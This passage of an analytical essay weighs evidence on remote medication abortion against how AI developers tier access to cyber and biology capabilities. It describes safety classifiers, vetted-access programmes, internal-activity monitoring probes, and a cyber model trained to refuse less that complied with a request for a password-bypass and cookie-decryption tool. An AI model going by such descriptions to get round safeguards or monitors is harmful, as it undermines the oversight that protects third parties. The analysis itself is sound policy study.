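Rates of serious adverse events are harder to compare, because there were only 15 events. The rate under the hybrid model was about two thirds of the earlier rate, but the interval around that ratio runs from roughly a quarter to 1.8. The study therefore cannot exclude a relative increase of 80 percent, though it does exclude an absolute increase of more than about 2 cases per 10,000 patients, or about 3 per 10,000 if the whole effect fell on the 61 percent who used telemedicine. Someone deciding whether to allow home use would probably care more about the absolute figure.

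Treatment succeeded for 99.2 percent of telemedicine patients and 98.1 percent of clinic patients in the same months, a result even more favourable to telemedicine than the before-and-after comparison. Aiken and colleagues suggest that patients at home could choose a better time to take the medicines. Selection seems at least as likely an explanation, because patients whose history made telemedicine unsuitable went to the clinic. The before-and-after comparison avoids this problem by including all patients.

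The larger weakness is that the researchers did not follow up with every patient. They relied on the providers' own records and incident reports, extracted six weeks after the study period, so they could have missed complications treated elsewhere, as the official English figures can. They checked with the national regulator, which had no cases that the providers didn't already know about, and they argue that any underreporting should affect both groups equally. That is plausible, since patients in both groups completed the abortion at home. Equal underreporting would not bias the comparison between the groups, but the reported complication rates could still be too low.

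Three of the five authors worked for the providers whose service they evaluated, and the lead author sat on the council of the British Society of Abortion Care Providers. The paper cites a Scottish cohort in which researchers followed up all 663 patients and checked hospital records. They found a 98 percent success rate and no transfusions or admissions for infection.

### What zero events can rule out

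Nobody in the English and Welsh cohort died, as far as the records show. How reassuring that is depends on how many patients there were. Suppose an event has a true probability p for each patient. The chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

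p ≈ 3/n

For the 18,435 telemedicine patients, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the death rate is 3/18,435, or about 1 in 6,100. The true rate could still be 1 in 10,000.

If the risk of death with a clinic visit were 1 in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, a group of 18,435 patients would have an 83 percent chance of no deaths. If telemedicine made the risk ten times higher, the chance of no deaths would still be 16 percent, so a study of this size could miss a tenfold increase. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 patients with no deaths, and only a little over 200,000 people have abortions in the UK each year, by Aiken and colleagues' figures.

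The rule also assumes that the researchers learned of every event. If the records capture only a fraction c of events, the bound becomes 3/(cn). With half the events missing, data on 18,435 patients can exclude only rates above about 1 in 3,100. The Scottish cohort had much better follow-up, but with 663 patients its bound is about 1 in 220. It helps to have both studies because they have different weaknesses.

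The 3/n formula also applies only when no events were observed. Three telemedicine patients needed a transfusion, and the corresponding upper bound on that risk is about 1 in 2,400.

### Telemedicine in other countries

Cochrane's *Is the use of telemedicine services for medical abortion better* summarises a 2025 review of 22 studies from 10 middle- and high-income countries, with 131,278 participants. In nine studies, telemedicine was the main form of care from the first consultation to follow-up. The reviewers found moderate-certainty evidence that using telemedicine this way makes little or no difference to the success of the abortion or the chance of a continuing pregnancy. The evidence on transfusions and emergency visits was of low certainty, and the reviewers could not say whether telemedicine affects hospital admissions.

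This pattern is to be expected because transfusions are rare. A few thousand patients are enough to compare success rates, but comparing transfusion rates takes far more. Cochrane also notes that most participants were nine weeks pregnant or less and that most studies still used some clinic care to confirm the length of the pregnancy or the outcome. Five of the nine studies of full telemedicine omitted routine scans, laboratory tests and physical examinations beforehand.

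Grossman, Raifman and Morris (2024), in *Mail-Order Pharmacy Dispensing of Mifepristone for Medication Abortion After In-Person Screening*, studied US patients whom clinicians had assessed face to face and who then got their medicines from a mail-order pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *Mail-Order Mifepristone Effective, Feasible for Medication Abortion* (2024), the cohort covered 510 abortions at up to 63 days of pregnancy, from 11 clinics in seven states, and the researchers judged the arrangement effective and acceptable. This is evidence that patients don't need to collect the pills in person. The cohort was too small to rule out rare events, since one that never occurred in 510 cases could still have a true rate of about 1 in 170. The study also didn't test remote assessment. The US online service described earlier is more relevant to that question, because most of its users had no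 scan.

### Self-management with lay support

Accompaniment groups are networks of trained volunteers who guide people through an abortion, usually by phone and often where the law restricts clinical care. *Effectiveness of self-managed medication abortion with accompaniment support in Argentina and Nigeria* (Moseson, Jayaweera and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,051 people recruited after they called one of two such groups. They completed a survey before taking the medicines and answered follow-up calls one and three weeks later. Some used misoprostol alone and others combined it with mifepristone.

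Of the 593 people who used misoprostol alone, 586 (99 percent) reported a complete abortion without surgery, as did 334 of the 356 (94 percent) who used it with mifepristone. Ibis Reproductive Health's *World Health Organization abortion care guidelines* gives a combined figure of 96.9 percent. The higher rate for misoprostol alone is odd, because mifepristone is usually added to make treatment more effective. The groups may have differed in other ways, including how easily people could reach a surgeon. People who cannot get surgery will not report having had it, so these rates partly measure access to care.

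Legal restrictions prevented the researchers from enrolling a comparison group in clinics, so they used results from past clinical trials and limited this comparison to pregnancies under nine weeks. The hypothesis for this comparison, given in the ISRCTN trial registry entry *Studying Accompaniment model Feasibility and Effectiveness*, was that self-management with support is no more than 5 percent less effective than care from a clinician. Both regimens met that margin. But patients in the old trials may have differed from hotline callers, and trial doctors may have performed surgery more readily than a caller would seek it, which would make self-management look more effective by comparison.

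Missing answers are another concern. If everyone outside the reported figures had needed surgery, only about 88 percent of those enrolled would have had a complete abortion without it. This assumption is deliberately harsh, and the team did reach another 47 participants after the study period. *Effectiveness of self-managed abortion during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports the same kind of check for 807 people who contacted a group in Lagos. Of the 768 who gave an outcome, 766 said the abortion was complete. Counting the missing cases as failures lowers the rate from 99.7 to 94.9 percent.

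The high success rates reported early in pregnancy are probably not just a result of people telling volunteers what the volunteers hoped to hear, because research with accompaniment groups evidently can detect failures when they are common. Ibis Reproductive Health also describes 316 people who managed abortions between 13 and 24 weeks with the support of these groups. Only 76 percent completed the abortion with medicines alone, and the figure rose to 94 percent with further medical treatment.

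There is much less evidence on serious harm. PR Newswire's *New study shows self-managed abortion with medication is safe* (2021), a release from the study team, reports no deaths or major adverse events among 949 people in Argentina and Nigeria. By the 3/n rule, that result excludes only rates above about 1 in 320. At the English and Welsh rate of roughly 3 serious events per 10,000, a group of that size would have no serious events about three-quarters of the time.

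Results also vary by setting. *Self-managed abortion as a humanitarian revolution* describes a remote Médecins Sans Frontières pilot in the Middle East, in which 86 percent of abortions succeeded without surgery. In the organisation's three-year project with sex workers in Africa, the figure was 97 percent among 423 women. A health authority should therefore be careful about applying the Argentine and Nigerian results to places with weaker support or less reliable access to a hospital.

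Setting WHO's certainty ratings for the three tasks beside the two main cohorts shows where the outcome data help.

| Task | WHO's certainty | Studies WHO reviewed | England and Wales, telemedicine | Argentina and Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging eligibility | Low | 4 | Clinician, from the patient's account | Caller, with a volunteer's guidance |
| Taking the medicines | Moderate for effectiveness, low for safety | 18 | Patient at home, with a phone line | Caller at home, with a volunteer's guidance |
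| Judging success | High | 10 | Patient, with a urine test | Caller, with a volunteer's guidance |

The English and Welsh cohort adds a great deal of data on remote assessment, but a clinician still asked the questions and could send a patient for a scan. There is much less evidence on people who judge their own eligibility without a clinician.

### The insurance-claims analysis

Hall and Anderson (2025) reached a very different result in *The Abortion Pill Harms Women*, written for the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative US think tank that opposes abortion. They analysed 865,727 mifepristone abortions from 2017 to 2023 in a commercial database of insurance claims. They reported that 10.93 percent were followed by a serious adverse event within 45 days, at least 22 times the "less than 0.5 percent" on the drug's label. They want the FDA to restore its original rules, including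 three office visits, and to reconsider its approval of the drug.

Claims data can capture complications that the English and Welsh records may miss. When a patient takes a complication to a different hospital, that hospital bills her insurer even if the abortion provider never hears of it. Hall and Anderson also point out that official US reports are incomplete, because prescribers now have to report an adverse event only when they know that the patient has died.

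Their result depends on how they used billing codes to identify abortions and injuries. They counted an abortion if the records contained a procedure code for medication abortion, a prescription for mifepristone, or a diagnosis of elective termination or unwanted pregnancy together with billing that matched the manufacturer's instructions. To identify injuries, they collected diagnosis and procedure codes from several official lists, and physicians on their team added a few more. The physicians graded the codes for severity and kept those they judged severe or life-threatening. The final list included infection, haemorrhage, transfusion, some hospital stays and emergency visits, ectopic pregnancy, repeat surgical abortion and a broad group of other complications.

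Much of the criticism was about emergency visits. Upadhyay (2025), in *Review of Hall and Anderson Report on Abortion Safety*, objects that the FDA's guidance does not treat a visit as a serious event in itself. If the hospital doesn't admit the patient, someone has to check whether another serious outcome occurred, such as a threat to life. In EPPC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Largest Study on Chemical Abortion* (2025), Hall and Anderson reply that they counted a visit only if the patient received treatment for a serious complication of the abortion, which excluded 72 percent of visits. They add that their rate of 4.7 percent is close to the rate of abortion-related emergency visits on the label, which is up to 4.6 percent.

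That reply weakens Hall and Anderson's headline 22-fold ratio. If the label reports emergency visits of up to 4.6 percent and serious reactions below 0.5 percent, the lower figure can't include most emergency visits. The ratio therefore compares a count that includes these visits with one that mostly leaves them out. This problem remains even though Hall and Anderson can fairly complain that the label never explains how its summary figure fits with its table.

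The category of other complications is even larger, with 49,169 cases, compared with 94,605 abortions with any serious event. EPPC says it consists overwhelmingly of two hospital billing groups for surgery or other operating-room procedures after an abortion, but also includes retained tissue, organ damage and a small number of cases of suicidal or homicidal thoughts. One patient can appear in several categories, so subtracting this category from the total would not give the number of abortions in the remaining categories.

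Retained tissue shows how much the definitions matter. Aiken and colleagues counted a patient who needed surgery to remove tissue as a failed treatment, while Hall and Anderson could count her as a serious adverse event. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting rates are not comparable. Definitions do not explain the whole gap, however. Adding every failed treatment in the hybrid group to its serious events gives

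(366 + 7) / 29,984 ≈ 1.2%

which is still only about a ninth of the American figure. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from complications that the British providers never heard about. Hospital-admission figures for England, as noted earlier, also run well above the providers' own reports once they include retained tissue. American patients may use emergency departments differently, and some US billing codes may describe less serious problems than Hall and Anderson assumed.

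Ectopic pregnancy has been much debated but has little effect on the total. Critics point out that mifepristone doesn't cause ectopic pregnancy. EPPC agrees, but counts the 3,062 cases because a prescriber should have ruled the condition out. Removing all of them would lower the headline rate by at most 0.35 percentage points.

Some of the patients may have been having miscarriages, since doctors prescribe mifepristone for those too. EPPC says it required a diagnosis of elective termination or unwanted pregnancy whenever a patient received mifepristone alone. This requirement did not cover patients who received mifepristone with misoprostol, a combination doctors also use for miscarriage. The data also exclude abortions that patients paid for in cash, which are common, and it is hard to say whether including them would raise or lower the rate.

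The Washington Post asked EPPC 20 questions for *Digging into the math of a study* and concluded that the headline number looks less solid once one examines the individual categories. EPPC did not submit the work for peer review. It argues that peer reviewers are biased against opponents of abortion and that replication matters more. It says anyone can buy the data and repeat the analysis. Replication is a reasonable standard, but Hall and Anderson did not name the database in their paper, which makes replication harder.

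The 10.93 percent figure is best read as a rough estimate of how often insured American patients had billed care for a problem that EPPC's physicians considered serious. It is poor evidence that one patient in nine suffers serious harm. It also can't be used to test premise 3, because it combines abortions with and without an in-person visit.

### Claims data before and after the US rule change

In February 2026, EPPC added a comparison of outcomes before and after July 13, 2020, when a court suspended the FDA's requirement to dispense mifepristone in person. The requirement returned for only three months of the period studied, in 2021. EPPC found a serious event rate of 10.15 percent before the court's decision and 11.50 percent after it. Recorded ectopic pregnancies rose from 0.27 to 0.41 percent.

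Most abortions after the change still involved in-person dispensing, so EPPC tried to work out how high the rate for remote dispensing must have been. If s is the remote share, and remote dispensing caused the entire increase, then

remote rate = 10.15% + 1.35% / s

A remote share of 10 percent gives a rate of 23.65 percent, and a share of 25 percent gives 15.55 percent. EPPC had no firm figure for the remote share and presents these results as illustrations.

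The weak point in EPPC's analysis is its assumption that nothing else changed. The pandemic changed how people used hospitals, and from 2022 new state bans changed who travelled for an abortion and when. EPPC's figures suggest that the rate moved for other reasons too. Its four-quarter averages ranged from 9.6 to 11.0 percent while the in-person requirement was in force, a difference as large as the increase it attributes to remote dispensing.

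The trend over time also makes a rate of 23.65 percent for remote dispensing look too high. EPPC estimates that the remote share of mifepristone abortions grew from almost nothing in 2020 to about 30 percent by the end of 2023. With a rate that high, this growth should have raised the overall rate by about 4 percentage points, but the four-quarter averages after the change stayed between 11.2 and 12.2 percent. Averaging would flatten some of the rise, but probably not most of it. The figures would fit better with a smaller effect of remote dispensing combined with some other change around 2020.

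The ectopic result is more credible because it has an obvious mechanism and Aiken and colleagues' data show a change in the same direction. But the rate was already 0.27 percent under the in-person requirement, so in-person visits evidently did not catch every case. To settle the question, researchers would need to identify the patients who received their medicines remotely and compare them with similar patients who did not.

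### The US patient agreement form

Supervision also includes paperwork. The FDA attaches conditions to mifepristone beyond its ordinary label, through a programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). One condition requires the patient to read and sign an agreement form that explains the risks and when to seek help. In June 2026 the agency was reviewing these conditions, as Mogensen (2026) reported in *FDA just launched a study on the abortion pill*.

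A randomised trial published in JAMA Internal Medicine in October 2026 tested whether patients learn anything from the form. Syfrah's *NCT07604675* (2026), a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the design. Daniel Grossman, who also led the mail-order study, ran the trial at five clinics in California, Colorado, Illinois, Kansas and Minnesota. Every patient first received standard counselling and the FDA's medication guide. Half then signed the form and took a 12-question test, and the other half took the test before seeing the form. The questions covered when to seek care, how well the treatment works, how to take the medicines, and the risks and side effects.

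Both groups knew the same amount, according to RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*. Everyone had already had counselling and the guide, so the trial measured what the form adds to them. It is good evidence that the form is redundant in clinics like these five, but it doesn't show what would happen if a service also dropped the counselling.

O'Bannon (2026), in *The Abortion Industry Doesn't Care if Women Die From Abortion Pills*, published by the anti-abortion outlet LifeNews, argues that participants could tell the right answers from the questions themselves. One question asked whether a patient who thinks she has an infection should contact a health care provider right away, and 590 of 592 participants correctly answered that she should. The two who got it wrong had not yet seen the form. O'Bannon has a point about this question. Harder questions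 would have made a better test, because when almost everyone answers correctly, there is little room for a difference between two groups, and participants may have relied on common sense as easily as on counselling.

The researchers also submitted the registry entry in May 2026, seven months after the last patient took part, so it cannot confirm that they chose their outcome in advance. And answering correctly in the clinic is different from feeling well informed later. In *Seeking HELP beyond the pill*, Tsulukidze, Di Cicco and colleagues (2026) examined women's accounts of the information they received and the gaps they perceived, starting with stories women had posted online. Some of these researchers work for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, and women who post their stories online may not be typical. But such accounts can reveal problems that a true-or-false test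 on the day would miss.

The trial measured knowledge, but the form is meant to prevent injuries. A trial that measured injuries directly would be very expensive. If serious events occur in about 3 patients per 10,000, as in the English and Welsh cohort, it would need nearly 80,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

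## How AI developers divide access to their models

AI developers speak of "capability" and "trusted access", and have no single number like gestational age to sort cases by. Testing premise 1 for AI therefore requires first finding out what their tiers measure.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A model that capable could presumably do damage before release if somebody stole it or it acted outside its instructions.

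OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general-purpose model from that summer, had reached only High.

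These ratings are judgements, and OpenAI sometimes has to act before it is sure of them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It took until 1 September to gather enough evidence to confirm one. Ultrasound estimates of gestational age are also inexact, but clinicians know roughly how many days they can be off by, while nobody can give a similar margin of error for a "High" rating.

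One rating also has to cover different kinds of danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the impact of an attack. Helping beginners repeat well-known attacks mostly increases the number of attackers, while helping an expert break into a power grid increases the damage per attack.

OpenAI's risk thresholds require the company to reduce a model's risk but let it choose how, so they don't determine who may use the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol for general use behind filters despite its High rating, and it responded to Astra's Critical rating by strengthening the safeguards for release. WHO, by contrast, lists who may provide care on each side of its 12-week line.

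### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general access, and Mythos is for vetted users.

Safeguard classifiers check each request to Fable for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model on them. If a classifier flags the request, a weaker model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

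Anthropic lifts some of these blocks for Mythos users, depending on their field. A vetted security team gets the model without the cyber blocks but with the biology blocks. At launch, Anthropic planned the reverse for biologists. Access is therefore set separately for each subject, and a user can be in the top tier for one and the bottom tier for another.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement through several versions of the model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, which costs the same.

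Ability does not reliably separate the tiers. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports some scores for Opus 5.5, a general-access model, with its safeguards switched off. On a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, it scored 67.6 percent, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7. It also did better at rediscovering known software vulnerabilities (81.3 percent to 78.3) and at designing proteins that bind to a target (82.6 to 79.1). Mythos 5.1 dates from September, and Opus 5.5 was on general release by early October. Within about five weeks, Anthropic was offering the public a model that was more capable in these areas than one it had reserved for vetted users, and the difference between the tiers was the safeguards.

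### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programmes for security professionals. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that protect critical software, and an earlier Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the generally available models block most cyber work because attackers could use the same skills as defenders. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, which is a strong argument for lifting those blocks for defenders.

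The new programme combines the two and has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
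| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews with the US government |

(A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system with the owner's permission, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.)

All three tiers include the same models: Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and their successors. A security team that moves from Defense to Red Team gets fewer blocks on the same models. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, even Specialized. These include extortion, denial-of-service attacks and damage in the physical world.

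Each higher tier permits more dangerous work and requires more proof from the applicant. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and some evidence of recent work. Applicants for Specialized Access must also detail what they cannot do in the Red Team tier. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators only need to defend their systems, which Defense Access covers.

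An in-house red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The developer uses this to check that the systems' owner, who would suffer if a test went wrong, has agreed to it. The requirement has no counterpart in home abortion, where the patient gives her own consent.

The developer decides who qualifies. Axios described the access programmes as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. WHO does not sell abortion pills, but a developer that tightens or loosens a tier is also choosing its customers. The US government takes part in reviews for the Specialized tier, which may offset this somewhat, but only in that tier, which is the smallest.

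### Daybreak and the completion rates

OpenAI introduced two tiers of access for vetted defenders in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives them general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the automatic filters that normally screen security requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security research. In August 2026 the newest of these was GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both individuals and organisations can get approval for either tier, whereas Anthropic admits individuals only to its Defense tier.

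OpenAI measured how often the models respond to advanced requests, such as getting around a login check or chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Vetting for Blue made almost no difference on this test. Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses most requests of this kind. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. In one example, a user asked for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without the filters, GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

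The test provides little evidence of how useful Blue is for its intended purpose, because the test's requests go beyond ordinary defence. OpenAI also wrote the test, and didn't give the number of requests in its announcement.

A completion rate measures how often a model complies with requests, and ability doesn't follow the same pattern. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits in a controlled setting. But it did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, probably because some of its reports were too short. GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue did best on a harder exploit-building test with a limit of 300 turns, even though it had refused 98 percent of the requests in another test. Refusals probably depend heavily on a task's wording and context, although OpenAI doesn't discuss this.

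OpenAI rated both models High, not Critical, so the jump from 1.5 to 95 percent took place within one capability level. If capability level corresponded to gestational age, the two models would be like two pregnancies in the same week under very different rules.

The figures do allow a rough estimate of how much work the vetting has to do. Suppose a share p of the advanced requests comes from people who intend harm, the model completes a fraction a of them, and each completed request does harm h on average. The expected harm per request is

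p × a × h

With h held constant, Daybreak Red is no more harmful per request than general access if

p(Red) × 0.95 ≤ p(general) × 0.015

p(Red) ≤ p(general) / 63

Vetting would have to cut the share of ill-intentioned requests by a factor of about 63. This rough benchmark ignores monitoring, which should lower the harm, and GPT-5.6-Cyber's extra skill at exploits, which could raise it. It also leaves out the good that defenders do with the answers, for which OpenAI might reasonably accept more expected harm. Still, a check that only halved the share of bad actors would fall far short.

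Vetting users also doesn't prevent a model from overstepping its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and misalignment can harm an honest user. It advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and to specify which systems the model may touch. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, introduced a newer model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

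### Access for biology

The biology programmes are similar, but they started later and are less open to individuals. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its mainline models for work such as vaccine development, diagnostics and genomics. Applicants must have a research purpose that fits their institutional mission, and may use the programme only for the activities in their approved application. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, apply separately.

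When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it initially sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Without any training for the task, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. However, Anthropic noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is more a warning sign than a demonstration that the model can design a weapon.

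In August Anthropic reduced the biology blocks by about 85 percent (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*) but kept them for subjects such as virology and toxicology. In an announcement about support for scientists, Anthropic also said Fable would still block professional biology and drug development. By November life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

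Fable is more likely to answer a student's question about cells than a professional's question about drug development, although answering the professional may be safer. The classifier has much more information about the subject and level of a request than about the person making it, so expertise can make a user less likely to get an answer until someone checks who they are.

### How directly the user can reach the model

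Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The risk is much lower if the user can only receive a particular product, such as a patch. Anthropic therefore began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a service that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, so that customers can benefit from the restricted model without being able to ask it for an exploit.

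The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has built a framework around a similar distinction. Carter and Butchello (2026) proposed it in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for specialised tools that predict or design biological structures and sequences, such as proteins and genomes. They first interviewed developers and funders who had tried or considered managing access, then took comments from 15 more people and held a workshop.

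One framework classifies each tool by risk, using four levels, and then by how the user gets access. A user may receive the full model (its code, training data and parameters), in which case the developer has no more control over it than over an open-weight model. Or the user may send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a copy that the developer hosts.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Check for the full model | Check for API access |
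|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | None | None |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identity and affiliation | None |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | Also a reason for access | Identity and affiliation |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Also a specific project | Also a reason for access |

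If r is the risk level and c the number of successive checks, the table reduces to

full model: c = r − 1

API: c = max(0, r − 2)

Hosting the tool therefore lowers the required vetting by exactly one level. Toh and Jain's highest-score rule makes no such reduction. Carter and Butchello also argue that an API can widen access, since many scientists lack the computers or expertise to run a full model themselves.

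The first check can be as simple as an institutional email address. Next, the developer might call the user or look at a government ID, and see whether they have published research. For a specific project, it would look for a grant or ask a colleague at the same institution. Carter and Butchello adapted these steps from companies that make synthetic DNA, which go further and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature on risky orders. Those companies ship physical material, while an AI tool provides only a design.

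Assigning the risk level is the hard part. Carter and Butchello note that it has no established best practices, and they offer their guidance as a starting point. They consider a tool riskier if it works across many organisms, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it draws on new experimental data. These factors can conflict. The gene-therapy tool in their example probably wouldn't work for other viruses, yet it ranks above a model that covers much of life, because nobody has validated the broader model in a laboratory. That ranking seems sensible, but someone more worried about breadth could reverse it.

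Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers all fall in the API column, since neither company hands over the full model. Claude Security restricts access further, because its users can't write their own prompts. Anthropic applies a similar rule to security firms that want to use their access on behalf of clients. These firms can apply to deliver finished work that their own staff have reviewed, or to offer a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model. They can't yet apply to offer a product that lets customers prompt the model.

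### Why no single quantity sorts AI cases

Any two pregnancies can be ranked by gestational age. An AI case has at least three parts, the model, the request and the user, and it is clear which of two cases is riskier only when these parts don't conflict. If a stranger asks two models the same question, the stronger model usually poses more risk. But a stranger might ask Fable how a known flaw works, while an accredited tester asks GPT-5.6-Cyber for a working exploit. The tester would get the more dangerous answer, and the stranger is more likely to be dishonest. Ranking these cases requires estimating how likely the tester is to misuse the exploit and how much damage that would do.

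Premise 1 holds for AI in a limited form. For a given request and kind of user, risk tends to rise with the model's capability, much as medical risk rises with gestational age for a given method. But developers' access tiers don't follow capability. Anthropic gives everyone access to the model behind Mythos with some subjects blocked, and OpenAI applies very different rules to two models at the same capability level.

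The low-risk tier in medication abortion consists of pregnancies below a certain week, while the low-risk tier for an AI model consists of whatever requests the filters let through and the model agrees to answer, which can include highly skilled work. Whether the AI tier is really low-risk depends largely on how well the filters and refusals work, so a defender of open access has to show that they do. A developer can't establish this by measuring the model's abilities alone.

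### Screening under general access, and the duties that come with vetting

Automatic screening under general access to AI can cover every request, whereas nobody watches each step of an abortion at home. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that reads Claude Opus 5's internal activity on every request and passes on anything it flags. General access does not entirely exclude human review, since Anthropic's rules for storing Fable traffic include a log of every time a person looks at the data.

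Vetted users face fewer blocks but more scrutiny. By default, the Cyber Verification Program requires them to let Anthropic retain their data and have people review automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support that review, so only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. Defense members must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys from them. Red Team members also need background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

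OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Its biology customers must have someone responsible for managing insider threats and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if use that breaks the terms leads to a third-party claim.

In medicine, more supervision mostly means more care for the patient, which the clinic has to provide. These AI duties fall on the user and mainly protect other people. Failing a check also has different consequences. A patient who turns out to be 13 weeks pregnant moves to more supervised care, while a security researcher whom Anthropic turns down keeps general access, with its filters, and can apply again after seven days.

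## Sorting cases correctly: self-assessment and verification

Premise 2 is that sorting works without supervision and the errors are few and tolerable. In medication abortion, most of the errors researchers have measured look like honest mistakes about dates or symptoms. An AI developer also has to deal with people who want to be in the wrong tier.

### Dating a pregnancy from the last period

Ralph, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of self-assessment of gestational duration among people seeking abortion*, surveyed 1,089 patients at seven US clinics before their ultrasound scans and compared the answers with the scans. A quarter of the patients were past 70 days of pregnancy, the limit on the FDA's label. Using the date of the last period alone would have wrongly placed 4.0 percent of all patients within that limit. Earlier studies in various countries had found rates between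 2.5 and 11.8 percent.

The formula for average harm in the low tier needs a slightly different number, the share of people placed in that tier who don't belong there. The date put about 672 patients under the limit, and 42 of them were really over it:

e = 42 / 672 ≈ 6%

This share depends on who comes to the clinic. A service whose patients are mostly six weeks pregnant would have a lower one.

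Ralph and colleagues also asked patients how many weeks pregnant they thought they were and when they thought they had conceived. Treating any answer over the limit as disqualifying cut the 4.0 percent to 2.7 percent. Three yes-or-no statements (more than ten weeks pregnant, more than two months pregnant, more than two missed periods) cut it to 2.3 percent, but wrongly excluded 27 percent of eligible patients, compared with 20 percent for the date alone. Most of the patients who were still missed were not far over the limit. They averaged about 83 days, just short of 12 weeks, though one was at 18 weeks.

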